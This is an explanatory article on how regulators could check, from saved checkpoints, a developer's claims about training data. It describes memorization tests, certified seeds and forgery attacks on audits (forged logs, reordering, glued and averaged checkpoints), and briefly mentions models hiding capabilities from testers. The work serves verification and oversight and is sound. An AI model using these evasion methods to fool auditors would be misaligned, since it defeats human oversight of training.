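# Checking a developer's training-data claims from saved model checkpoints

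## What a developer claims about training data and what checkpoints can show

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by running a great deal of text through it and adjusting the weights after each portion so that it predicts text better. What the model can do depends heavily on that text, so developers make claims about the text, some of which bear on safety. When OpenAI released a model with downloadable weights in 2025, it wrote in the documentation that it had filtered harmful content out of the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Outsiders mostly have to trust such claims. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI told the magazine that the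 large companies "are incredibly secretive" about such filtering.

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, if only so they can resume after a crash. These copies, called checkpoints, form a record that an outsider can compare with the developer's account of the training data.

A developer might say that it left hazardous biology papers out of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The claim is plausible because filtering is feasible and seems to work. Anthropic describes a procedure in which a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, the developer drops those above a threshold, and a new model trains from scratch on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of open-weight models, found that models trained on filtered data kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000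 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments). According to EleutherAI's blog post on the study, the filter processed more than 400 million documents, and the researchers drew on about 20,000 scientific papers that stand in for hazardous knowledge.

Now an inspector arrives to check. The developer gives her its training transcript, which consists of the declared data in order, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints. She searches the declared data for hazardous papers and finds none, but this doesn't show that the declared data produced the model. Questioning the finished model is a weak way to find out, because developers can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. She therefore has to rely on the checkpoints.

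### What training leaves behind

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch, a small portion of the training text, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network predicts the text badly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

W(i) = W(i−1) − η · ∇L

where W(i) stands for all the weights after step i, η is the learning rate (how large a shift to make), and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Large runs usually follow a more elaborate rule such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Those averages are the optimizer state, and a checkpoint should include them, because without them nobody can pick up the run at that point and reproduce what came next.

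Developers also keep some text out of training as a validation set. The loss on this set measures how well the network predicts text it was not trained on, which gives an auditor a baseline for judging the loss on text the developer says it used in training.

A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints, together with the data the developer used in it. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 18,000 steps at 491,520 tokens per batch. This comes to about 8.8 billion tokens, just under one epoch. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gives 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. An auditor has the weights from the start and end of each segment and must infer what happened in between.

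### How a declaration can be false

The verifier is the party that checks the claim, such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner. It faces three kinds of false claim about data.

- **Data addition:** the developer trained on everything it declared and on something else besides. Hidden biology papers are a case of this.
- **Data subtraction:** the developer declared data that it did not train on. This matters when the declared data is a selling point, for instance safety-related text that never went in.
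- **Data substitution:** the developer did both, so that the declared amount of data comes out right.

Substitution deserves its own name because it changes the evidence. Extra data tends to push the weights farther during a segment than the declared data would, and a verifier can look for that. If the developer also leaves out an equal amount of declared data, the excess movement may disappear, but the model then hasn't been trained on some declared documents, and Choi and colleagues rely on detecting that omission instead.

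Under their formal definition, a sound check accepts an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and rejects a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δ's are well below one half. It must do this against any cheat with a feasible amount of computing power. They break this definition into two conditions.

Uniqueness requires that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would have led to the same final weights under honest training. Without some restriction on how training begins, this condition fails trivially, because a developer could present the final weights as its random starting point and claim to have taken no training steps. A verifier therefore has to restrict which training runs it accepts. Choi and colleagues propose requiring a certified seed, which is a random seed computed from the declared data.

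Faithfulness requires the verifier to detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. These include made-up checkpoints and checkpoints from two separate runs spliced together and presented as one.

Hiding the 20,000 biology papers is a problem of faithfulness. Training on the declared data plus these papers produces slightly different weights than training on the declared data alone, so in principle the reported checkpoints don't match the developer's claim. But honest repetitions of the same training also produce slightly different weights, so the verifier has to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

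In the published version of their paper, Choi and colleagues replaced the two conditions with a list of attacks to defeat. They explain that deep learning theory is too immature to support a proof against every possible cheat. The conditions still help identify which part of a claim a test addresses, but no existing method guarantees either of them.

### Why the verifier does not train the model again

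The obvious check is to repeat the entire run on the declared data and see whether it produces the same weights, but this takes too much computing power to do routinely. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that did it for every model would need as much computing power for audits as all developers together use for training.

Even if a verifier could afford to repeat the whole training run, the same data, code and seed would not produce identical weights. Large clusters of chips introduce small rounding and timing differences, which grow as training goes on. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives this divergence as one reason a full re-run is unworkable. Checkpoints reduce both the cost and the divergence, because a verifier can retrain a single segment from one reported checkpoint and compare the result with the next (segment retraining). The differences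 then build up over only one segment, and the verifier pays only for the segments it picks.

Cryptography could make verification exact. A developer could attach to each training step a mathematical proof that it computed the step correctly, and the verifier could check the proof without repeating the work. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes these methods as usually too slow to be practical, and cites a recent system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. The GPT-2 model above is tiny by current standards but has twelve times as many weights.

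The remaining options are sampling and statistical tests, which will miss some false claims. Choi and colleagues say a check that takes much less computation than the original training is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few documents. They therefore model the developer as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. The verifier then only needs a chance of detection high enough to make lying not worth the risk.

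Shavit argues that the verifier benefits because the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can also keep some tests private, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A developer that refuses to cooperate raises suspicion, as a company does when it refuses a financial audit. Shavit expects developers to accept verification far more readily if it adds 1% to their computing costs than if it adds 20%. These points assume that the developer has something to lose from exposure. If it no longer cares, a high chance of detection provides a warning but doesn't deter violations.

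### From ownership disputes to arms control

Checkpoint audits began as a way to prove that training had been done, rather than to check claims about data. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was designed to let a company show that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen and claimed, and to let a developer check training done on untrusted machines. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data batches used between them, and a verifier re-runs a selection of the logged steps. The method is meant to catch someone who wants credit for training without doing the computation. Its threat model excludes anyone willing to use as much computation as the original run.

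The original analysis concluded that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training, but later researchers produced forgeries that passed the check with little work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both robustness to such forgeries and the growing size of training runs as unsolved problems. *SciCheck* (2026) still describes the original scheme as one that an adversary can satisfy with less work than honest training.

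Shavit applied the idea to regulation. He proposed that special firmware on AI chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in memory, and that developers be required to produce a training transcript accounting for each snapshot inspectors find. This makes the problem harder in two ways. The suspect actually trained the model and knows exactly how, whereas a thief has to reconstruct the training history from outside. And a developer hiding a forbidden run might willingly pay double the training cost to do so. Shavit defined this stricter requirement but left it as an open problem.

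Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, then focused on verifying the training data, which they called proof-of-training-data, and left out the other training settings Shavit had wanted to verify. They tested their methods on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. Besides the certified seed, they contributed memorization tests, which check whether a model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it. They describe their work as an initial proposal that has not been proven robust.

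*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, sets out six largely independent layers of verification for AI treaties: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layer with the power meters also includes re-running training between randomly chosen neighbouring checkpoints. The re-runs test whether the declared training happened as described, and the meters test whether the chips also did undeclared work.

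The combination also helps against forgery. If the meters limit how much computing a developer could have spent on faking a transcript, the verifier faces something closer to the easier problem that Jia and colleagues started from. Baker and colleagues caution that these methods have had only limited experimental testing and may not stop attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The meters would do little to detect the biology papers, though. If each of the 20,000 papers has 10,000 tokens, which is a rough guess, together they make up 200 million tokens, or 0.002% of the work in a ten-trillion-token run. Baker and colleagues expect this sort of accounting to suit situations where a small undeclared fraction is tolerable.

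### What the verifier sees, and what it cannot see

The methods of Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the training data, weights and code, that the developer trusts it to keep them secure, and that it has hardware able to reproduce segments of the run. Developers guard all three closely, so this is a large assumption. To soften it, Shavit suggests that the developer first hand over only hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit it to particular files, and later supply the files themselves inside a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The methods also assume that the data exists before training starts. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its training material as it goes, so the methods mainly suit pretraining claims like the one about biology papers.

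Even with full access, it is much easier for a verifier to show that a developer used its declared data than to show that it used nothing else. The verifier has the text of every declared document and can test whether the checkpoints around the right moment show traces of it, but it does not get the text of undeclared documents. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment of a GPT-2 run, their memorization test on the declared data showed no difference, because the model had still learned that data. *Training Witnesses* likewise objects that tests of this kind can find the expected traces of every declared document without ruling out undeclared ones. The claim about the biology papers is of the harder kind, because it concerns what the developer did not use.

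A verifier can often know what the developer says it left out, even though it cannot know everything the developer might have added. It may have copies of the 20,000 papers, or ask for the documents the filter removed, and look for traces of them in the checkpoints. This search would miss hazardous text that is in neither set.

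## Before training: fixing the starting weights and the data order

If a developer can freely choose its starting weights and data order, its training transcript can reproduce perfectly from one checkpoint to the next and still contain a false list of documents. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published several ways to exploit this freedom, mostly while looking for weaknesses in proof-of-learning.

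### How a false transcript can pass

Suppose a developer trained a model on the biology papers and wants a transcript that reaches the same weights from clean data. Training normally starts from random weights. In an initialization attack, the developer chooses starting weights that are already close to the finished model's and claims they are random, so a little training on clean data is enough to reach the final weights. A verifier can test whether the starting weights look random, but Choi and colleagues report that these tests are loose enough for an attacker to evade.

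A synthetic-data attack exploits the training steps instead. A developer who knows the current weights can craft a batch that moves them in a chosen direction, by slightly altering real documents or generating new ones. A reordering attack steers the weights with ordinary documents by choosing their order, so a verifier reading the declared data would find nothing odd.

Forged transcripts keep the real checkpoints and change only the list of documents. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea, which they call forgeability, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, while studying how a developer might prove that it had removed someone's data from a model. One dataset forges another if, for every recorded step, it contains a batch that produces the same update up to a small error. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership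 Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forgeability to build logs that appear to prove a model was never trained on a particular example. This worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They had already shown in a 2022 workshop paper that forged transcripts can support false claims about training data. Their method failed on outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data.

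Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether a verifier could catch these forgeries by re-running the recorded steps. They recomputed the logs of four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and took the largest deviation as the hardware noise to expect from an honest log. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, re-running the forged steps at 32-bit precision gave weights that differed from the recorded ones by at least 10,000 times that noise. In bfloat16, a lower-precision number format common in training large models, the difference was about 100 times the noise. When the forger had to replace only one example in a batch of 100, the difference in bfloat16 was sometimes no larger than the noise.

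The biology papers would often be the easier case for a forger. With batches of the size Choi and colleagues used, a ten-trillion-token run has about 20 million batches. The 20,000 papers would fall into roughly one batch in a thousand, and a paper of 10,000 tokens would make up about 2% of its batch. But hazardous biology papers may count as outliers in a collection of general web text. None of these experiments forged the log of a large language model, so it isn't clear how often such a forgery would go undetected.

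### Computing the seed from the data

Choi and colleagues address this by taking the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. Training software already generates both from a random seed, a number that determines all of a random-number generator's output. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute that seed from the declared data.

1. The developer runs each document through a public cryptographic hash function, H. The result is a short string of fixed length that nobody can predict without running the function.
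2. It joins these hashes end to end in the dataset's original order, adds a 32-bit number of its own choosing, s_rand, and hashes the whole string again:

   s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents and ∘ means joining end to end. The developer feeds s into two public generators, one that produces the starting weights and one that produces a shuffled order for the documents. The developer then holds out the last documents in that order as the validation set and trains on the rest in sequence.

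The verifier repeats the calculation and rejects the transcript if the starting weights don't match. It can compare the weights directly because no training noise has built up yet. The calculation also fixes the validation set, so the developer cannot pick text that would distort the verifier's baseline.

The verifier needs only the hashes of the documents for this check, so the developer can keep the text private. If the developer arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, it can later reveal single documents and show that they belonged to the set. A verifier with its own copies of the biology papers could also hash them and search the list for matches, though this would find only exact copies.

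A toy example shows how the seed depends on the data. The dataset has five one-word documents: cat, dog, hen, owl and pig. Each letter is written as its two-digit place in the alphabet, so cat becomes 03 01 20, or 30120. The toy hash squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 997, which gives 232, 094, 226, 597 and 556 for the five documents. Joining these hashes and then the developer's own number, 005, gives 232094226597556005, which hashes to the seed 569.

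For the generator, square the seed, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 997, and repeat on the result. The first five outputs go to the five documents, which then train in order from the lowest number to the highest, with the last one held out. Divide the sixth output by 500 and subtract 1 to get the starting value of a model with a single weight. Now change one letter, so that cat becomes bat:

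| | First document is "cat" | First document is "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the first document | 232 | 496 |
| Seed | 569 | 896 |
| Starting weight | 0.522 | −0.822 |
| Training order | owl, dog, pig, hen | pig, hen, bat, dog |
| Held-out document | cat | owl |

The other four documents are the same in both columns, but the new seed changes the order in which they train. Squares leave only 499 different remainders when divided by 997, so anyone could quickly try every possible toy seed. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, which is too many to search.

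This sensitivity undercuts all three attacks. The developer can no longer pick a convenient starting point, because it can only try inputs and see which starting weights result. If it edits a document to steer the weights at some step, the edit changes the seed, so training never reaches the weights it was aiming at. A batch that pushed any weights in a chosen direction would avoid this problem, but Choi and colleagues know of no method for making one. If the developer deletes a biology paper from the list after training, the shorter list produces different starting weights from those used in the real run.

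Choi and colleagues argue this but did not test it. Their experiments leave out initialization and synthetic-data attacks because, they say, the seed already deals with them. The seed also has to be in place before the first training step, so a verifier cannot use it on an existing model unless the developer happened to follow the procedure. Matching starting weights don't show that the developer then followed the prescribed data order. To check that, the verifier needs a separate statistical test based on how well each checkpoint predicts recently used text. This test can only show which segment of training, between two checkpoints, a document was used in, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

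### What four billion seeds allow

Choi and colleagues include s_rand so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. It also lets a dishonest developer search 2³² (about 4.3 billion) permitted seeds for a useful one.

Rough arithmetic suggests that searching many random starts for the one closest to a target gains little. Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. For the GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, if each starting weight is an independent random draw, a start typically has a similarity of about 0.0001, positive or negative, to any fixed target. The best of 4.3 billion starts reaches about 0.0006, which is still almost exactly a right angle.

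The developer can influence the data order a little more. With 18 segments, the chance that a given seed sends seven chosen documents to one chosen segment is 1 in 18⁷, or about 1 in 612 million, so a search of every seed would probably find several that do this. It would probably find none that do this for eight documents.

A developer can get past the 32-bit limit, because adding a stray space to any document also produces a new seed. But even if it somehow tried 2⁶⁴ seeds, it would raise the best similarity only to about 0.0008 and control which segment about 15 documents fall in, out of the millions in a real dataset.

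### Whether another start could lead to the same weights

If training ended at the same weights wherever it began, a developer could declare clean data, compute the seed honestly, train, and arrive at the weights it had earlier produced with the biology papers. Choi and colleagues sketch an informal argument that no feasible search would find a seed for which this works.

The hidden units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, moves the weights but doesn't change what the network computes. Because of this symmetry, a layer with 100 hidden units has 100! equivalent arrangements, or about 10¹⁵⁸. For a deep network, the total is the product of the counts for each layer.

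The usual training methods preserve this symmetry. If a run starting from weights W₀ ends at W_f, then a run on the same data from a rearranged W₀ ends at W_f rearranged in the same way. Standard random initialization makes both starting points equally likely, so both end points are equally likely too.

If k of these equally likely end points all lie more than 2r apart, at most one of them can be within distance r of a given target A, since two points that close to A would be within 2r of each other. The chance of ending within r of A is therefore at most 1/k. If k is near 10¹⁵⁸, even trying billions of seeds would leave the chance of ending there negligible.

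The weak point is the assumption that the rearranged end points lie far apart, which is sometimes false. In a linear model, which has a single layer, the loss can have one lowest point, and training moves toward it from any start. The assumption can also fail for a two-layer network. If every correct answer in its training data is zero, the network can end with all its weights at zero, and rearranging them changes nothing. Choi and colleagues cite experiments in which large networks end in many different places, but they leave open what would guarantee enough distance. A verifier can check the assumption for a particular model by rearranging its final weights and measuring how far they move.

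The argument also assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, which no real hash function does, and that the developer trains honestly from the starting point it was given.

### Data that arrives in batches

Some developers don't have all their data when training starts. Choi and colleagues extend the method to this case by having the developer compute a new seed from each new dataset, use it to shuffle that dataset, and continue training from the current weights. Each dataset has to be large enough that the developer cannot search for an order it likes. Twelve documents have only about 479 million possible orders, so 4.3 billion seeds would let a developer obtain almost any of them. Thirteen documents have more orders than there are seeds, and thousands of documents have far more than anyone could search.

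### What the seed does not stop

A developer can start from the certified weights and then cheat in the training code. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies how a court or patent office could tell a model's real trainer from a thief. Its analysis assumes an honest starting point, so the attacks it describes would still work with a certified seed.

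In one of these attacks, the training code pulls the weights toward a model the developer already has. Choi and colleagues' verifier receives the code and could look for this, but Chang and colleagues expect developers to submit executable programs, whose inner workings are hard to check. In another attack, which others had published earlier, the forger declares a learning rate so small that the declared steps barely move the weights, then passes off the real movement as hardware noise. This works if the verifier allows a fixed amount of noise per step. Choi and colleagues instead divide the mismatch by the average distance that the reported and re-run weights moved. If only the reported weights moved, the result is 2, the highest possible value.

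Chang and colleagues propose a repair that does not use the training data. The verifier constructs artificial data that would reproduce the recorded path of the weights, trains fresh models on it, and measures their accuracy. An honest record should yield better artificial data than a forged one. In tests on image classifiers with large enough artificial datasets, the honest record beat all seven forgeries, and its models were 1.07 to 1.41 times as accurate as those from the best forgery. With smaller artificial datasets it sometimes lost. The method chooses the most convincing of several competing records, which suits an ownership dispute, but a regulator checking a claim about biology papers has only one record. Like the original proof-of-learning work, the study considers only forgers who want to use less computation than honest training requires.

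Other proposals also fix the starting conditions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the developer publish a commitment to the dataset, a digest of the starting weights and, in its public mode, a seed that determines which data are sampled in training. *Training Witnesses* assumes that the verifier holds the initial weights and optimizer state, and records a hash of the data at every step. A verifier using this method would still want to know where those weights came from.

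The seed checks cannot detect extra training data. A developer can compute the seed from its declared documents, start from the right weights, keep the declared order and still insert batches of undeclared biology papers between the declared ones. When the verifier recomputes the seed, it will match. Choi and colleagues classify this as data addition and rely on other tests to find it. The seed does force the developer to plan the omission before training starts. If hazardous papers get through the filter into the declared data, the developer cannot secretly remove them from the list afterwards.

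## Checking that the declared data was used

A developer could compute the certified seed honestly and then hand over checkpoints from some other run. Retraining every segment would expose this, but it would take as much compute as the original training.

Choi and colleagues found a check that needs much less computation. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it than it did before, and this advantage fades as the model trains on other text. As far as they knew, nobody had documented this effect. A verifier can therefore run a small sample of a declared segment through checkpoints saved before and after that segment, and see whether the improvement appears where the transcript places it.

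### The memorization score

For a text d and a checkpoint with weights W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

with both losses measured at W. A higher score means that the model predicts d better, compared with text it never trained on.

The score alone is a poor guide, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. The tests therefore use the memorization delta, which is the change in the score over a segment. If Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i, then

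Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.40 to 3.38 over a segment. The loss on a dense technical article from that segment falls from 3.60 to 3.50, so its score rises from −0.20 to −0.12 and its delta is +0.08. The loss on a simple news story from a different segment falls from 3.10 to 3.08. Its score is much higher but stays at 0.30, so its delta is zero. Only the technical article improved by more than the model did in general.

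The update rule shows why this happens. In a batch of B examples, training shifts the weights by −η times the average of the examples' gradients. If d is not in the batch, its loss falls only to the extent that the other texts' gradients point the same way as its own, and held-out text benefits from this general improvement too. If d is in the batch, the average includes d's own gradient, and to a first approximation this changes the loss on d by a further

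−(η/B) · ‖∇L(d)‖²

where ‖∇L(d)‖ is the length of d's gradient. A square is never negative, so the extra term never raises the loss. Later steps adjust the weights to other texts and gradually undo the gain. The score therefore peaks right after the step that used d, and the first checkpoint after that step gives the verifier its highest reading.

Large runs use Adam rather than this plain rule, so the formula only roughly estimates the size of the effect. It suggests that the effect shrinks as the learning rate η falls, which causes trouble late in training.

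### Testing the declared order

The first test asks whether the declared segment explains a checkpoint better than a random selection of the declared data would. For each segment i, the verifier:

1. draws a random sample of examples from the segment and another from the whole declared training set;
2. computes every sampled example's memorization delta between Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ;
3. takes the median delta of the whole-dataset sample as a threshold;
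4. counts how many examples from the segment exceed the threshold.

If the segment has no special connection to the checkpoint, each of its examples has an even chance of exceeding the median, so the number that exceed it behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Suppose 65 of 100 examples exceed it. The chance of getting 65 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.002, so the verifier can conclude that the segment and the checkpoint are connected. This is a one-sided binomial test, in which a low p-value here supports the developer's claim.

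The verifier needs more examples to detect a weaker effect. If 55 of 100 examples are above the median, the p-value is 0.18, which is inconclusive, but 550 of 1,000 gives about 0.0009. If only 51% of a segment's examples exceed the median, the verifier needs more than 20,000 of them for similar confidence. When a segment fails, Choi and colleagues suggest repeating the test on a larger sample before retraining the segment or rejecting the transcript. The verifier can also add up the counts from all checkpoints to test the overall order, which takes relatively few examples from each.

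A developer can pass this test even after skipping much of the declared data. Suppose 95% of a segment's examples would exceed the median after honest training, but the developer skipped half the segment. About half of the skipped examples would still exceed the median, so about 72% of the whole segment would. In a sample of 100, that gives a p-value far below 0.001. The order test can show that the developer used some of the declared segment, but the verifier needs a second test to estimate how much.

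### How much of the declared data could be missing

The second test uses the examples that improved least. The verifier computes the deltas of a sample of validation examples over the segment, finds their 10th percentile, and measures what share of the segment's own examples falls below it. Training on an example usually raises its delta, so few of the examples the developer actually used should fall that low. Examples the developer skipped should fall there about as often as validation examples, because the model trained on neither.

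Let q be the share of honestly used examples in the bottom tenth, and κ the fraction of the segment that the developer skipped. The share that the verifier observes is then

(1 − κ) · q + κ · 0.10

The first term cannot be negative, so the observed share is at least κ · 0.10. Dividing by 0.10, the validation set's own share, gives a number λ that is at least as large as κ. Choi and colleagues call λ an upper bound on the data subtraction. (The formula in their preprint has one inequality the wrong way round, so it would select the top tenth, but the text describes the bottom.)

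The bound is useful only when q is small. The table compares two hypothetical models. In the first, training leaves a strong trace, and 0.5% of the examples that were actually used in training fall in the bottom tenth. In the second, the trace is faint, and 8% fall there.

| Share of the segment skipped | Bound λ, strong trace | Bound λ, faint trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.81 |
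| 50% | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When the data leaves a strong trace, the bound is close to the true value, so a bound of 0.05 rules out any large omission. If the trace is faint, even an honest developer gets a bound of 0.80, and the verifier learns almost nothing from it.

λ is only an upper bound on how much data the developer could have skipped, so a high reading doesn't prove that it skipped any. The verifier can use high readings to choose which segments to retrain, and retraining can then show whether the developer skipped data in them.

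Sample size matters more here than in the order test because the verifier is counting rare events. In the main GPT-2 experiment, each segment holds 480,000 sequences if a sequence is 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum. A 1% sample is then 4,800 sequences. In the strong-trace example, about 24 of them would fall in the bottom tenth after honest training, and about 47 if the developer had skipped 5%. Chance variation is about 5, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. With a sample of 100 sequences, the expected counts would be about 0.5 and 1, which are too close for the verifier to distinguish.

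Choi and colleagues allow any cutoff well below one half and recommend repeating the calculation with several cutoffs to check that the answer holds.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on the 124-million-weight GPT-2 model described earlier, with its 18 checkpoints over 8.8 billion tokens. They trained it on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and ran all their experiments on four graphics cards. They also used the published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. They took blocks of Pythia's 144 checkpoints from the start, middle and end of training.

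For GPT-2, the average score of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, though the first segment stood out only marginally. The pattern held on a second pass through the data in a new random order. It disappeared when the training order differed from the declared one, so it depends on when the model was trained on the text. Most individual examples exceeded the median at the matching checkpoint, so a sparse sample is enough.

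They then trained GPT-2 while skipping 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. They computed the bound from a 1% sample, repeating this with 20 random seeds. The bound consistently separated honest segments from those with 5% skipped, and it changed little with the choice of cutoff. It was also tight for honest training of the two larger Pythia models, though it loosens as checkpoints get farther apart.

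For hidden training, the bound matters in cases of data substitution, where the hidden data replaces some of the declared text. The 20,000 biology papers would replace little of it. Spread evenly over a ten-trillion-token run, their roughly 200 million tokens would replace 0.002% of every segment, which is 1/2,500 of the smallest omission the experiments tested. If they all replaced text in a single segment of 10 billion tokens, 2% of that segment's declared text would be missing, still less than half the smallest omission tested.

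If the developer adds the papers and leaves nothing out, both tests come out normal.

### What the tests cost

Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step on the same text, because the verifier doesn't need the gradient. For each segment, the verifier computes losses for:

- the segment's sample at two checkpoints;
- the whole-dataset sample at one;
- the validation sample at one.

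The verifier can reuse its earlier measurements for the last two samples if it uses the same examples throughout. With 1% samples, the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training run.

This figure excludes retraining, which could easily take more compute than the tests if many segments are suspicious. Both tests depend on the number of examples sampled, not the fraction of the segment, so a verifier of a much larger run could probably sample less than 1% of each segment. Choi and colleagues could sometimes see the memorization pattern in a 0.1% sample.

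### Checkpoints that don't belong together

The tests also help detect transcripts whose checkpoints did not all come from a single run. In a glued transcript, the early checkpoints come from one run and the later ones from another. The final model may have trained on undeclared data before the join.

Two separate runs end up with weights that are far apart, so the most obvious sign that they have been joined is a large jump between checkpoints at the join. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-2 by switching runs after the ninth checkpoint, and the jump was clearly visible.

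Memorization scores can also reveal a join. The order test may miss it, because the checkpoint just after the join may really have trained on the text declared for that segment. But a checkpoint from an honestly reported run also predicts text from several earlier segments a little better than unseen text. Checkpoints after a join lack this advantage for all the text the transcript places before it, because the second run never used that text at the declared time. In the simulation, the scores for earlier segments dropped abruptly at the join.

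To see this, the verifier has to compute losses for each segment's sample at several later checkpoints, which adds to the 1.3%. The verifier also needs a model whose scores fade slowly. Choi and colleagues used all of the training data to plot this example, for clarity, so the plot doesn't show how small a sample would be enough.

An interpolated transcript avoids the sudden jump by filling the gap with invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of two real ones. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint, then created the checkpoints between it and the final one by averaging the two. They showed that the averages can be chosen to match the validation loss of honest training exactly, so a verifier who checked only the loss would see nothing wrong.

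Memorization scores computed on a 1% sample revealed the averaged checkpoints. An average of two sets of weights was not most recently trained on the segment declared for it, so the score for that segment doesn't peak at the matching checkpoint. Choi and colleagues got the same result with the 1-billion-weight Pythia model when they replaced the checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th with averages.

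### Where the signal fades

The subtraction bound failed on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights. The bound was loose there even for honest training, much as in the table's faint-trace column. Near the end of that model's training, the deltas for text it had just trained on overlapped closely with those for validation text. The 1-billion-weight model still showed a clear effect at its last checkpoints.

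The verifier can't tell from a failed test whether the developer cheated or the signal was too weak. If the signal was too weak, an honest developer's late segments would be flagged, and the verifier would use its retraining budget on them.

Choi and colleagues attribute the late weakness to the shrinking learning rate, and later work supports them. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining the model on 4 trillion tokens, the institute trained it on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate steadily to zero. Banaei and colleagues re-ran this last stage, replacing a small part of the text with documents of their own. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each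 pair to train on. They compared the result with the institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

Before the model trained on a document, its advantage over the original run was practically the same on that document as on the other document in the pair, which was never used in training. At the next checkpoint, the advantage was clearly larger on the document it had trained on. For documents used in the first 4,000 steps of a stage of about 24,000, this difference peaked at 0.084 per token on average, in the units of the loss. For those used after step 20,000, it was 0.022. The mixture of data may also have changed during the stage, and Banaei and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the learning rate.

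Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a 100-million-weight model on 500 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. At checkpoints between 20 and 500 billion tokens, they compared the loss on recent training text with the loss on unseen text, which is the same measure as the memorization score. The curves for the different checkpoints lay on top of one another, so the age of the run alone did not weaken the signal, at least in this small model.

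A verifier can therefore use the same test late in training, but needs larger samples. It can choose the sample size based on the learning rate declared in the transcript.

### Larger models and later studies

The audit tests date from 2023, and Choi and colleagues tried them only on models of up to 1 billion weights. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a re-run of the order test or the subtraction bound on a larger model. *Training Witnesses* compared these statistical tests with its own system, which re-runs a random 1% of training steps, and reported lower detection rates for the tests, especially when the developer had added data.

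In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured the underlying effect in larger models, namely Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. To estimate how much training on a text improves a model's prediction of it, they used difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They took the change in performance on the trained text over some period and subtracted the change on held-out text over the same period. Apart from a scale factor, the result is the average memorization delta.

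The effect appeared just after training in every segment, even though the test sampled only 100 sequences per segment, about 0.01% of the million or so it contained. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and its strength rose and fell with the learning rate. The 70-million-weight model showed no lasting effect, which suggests that a verifier could not use older segments to spot a glued transcript of a model that small.

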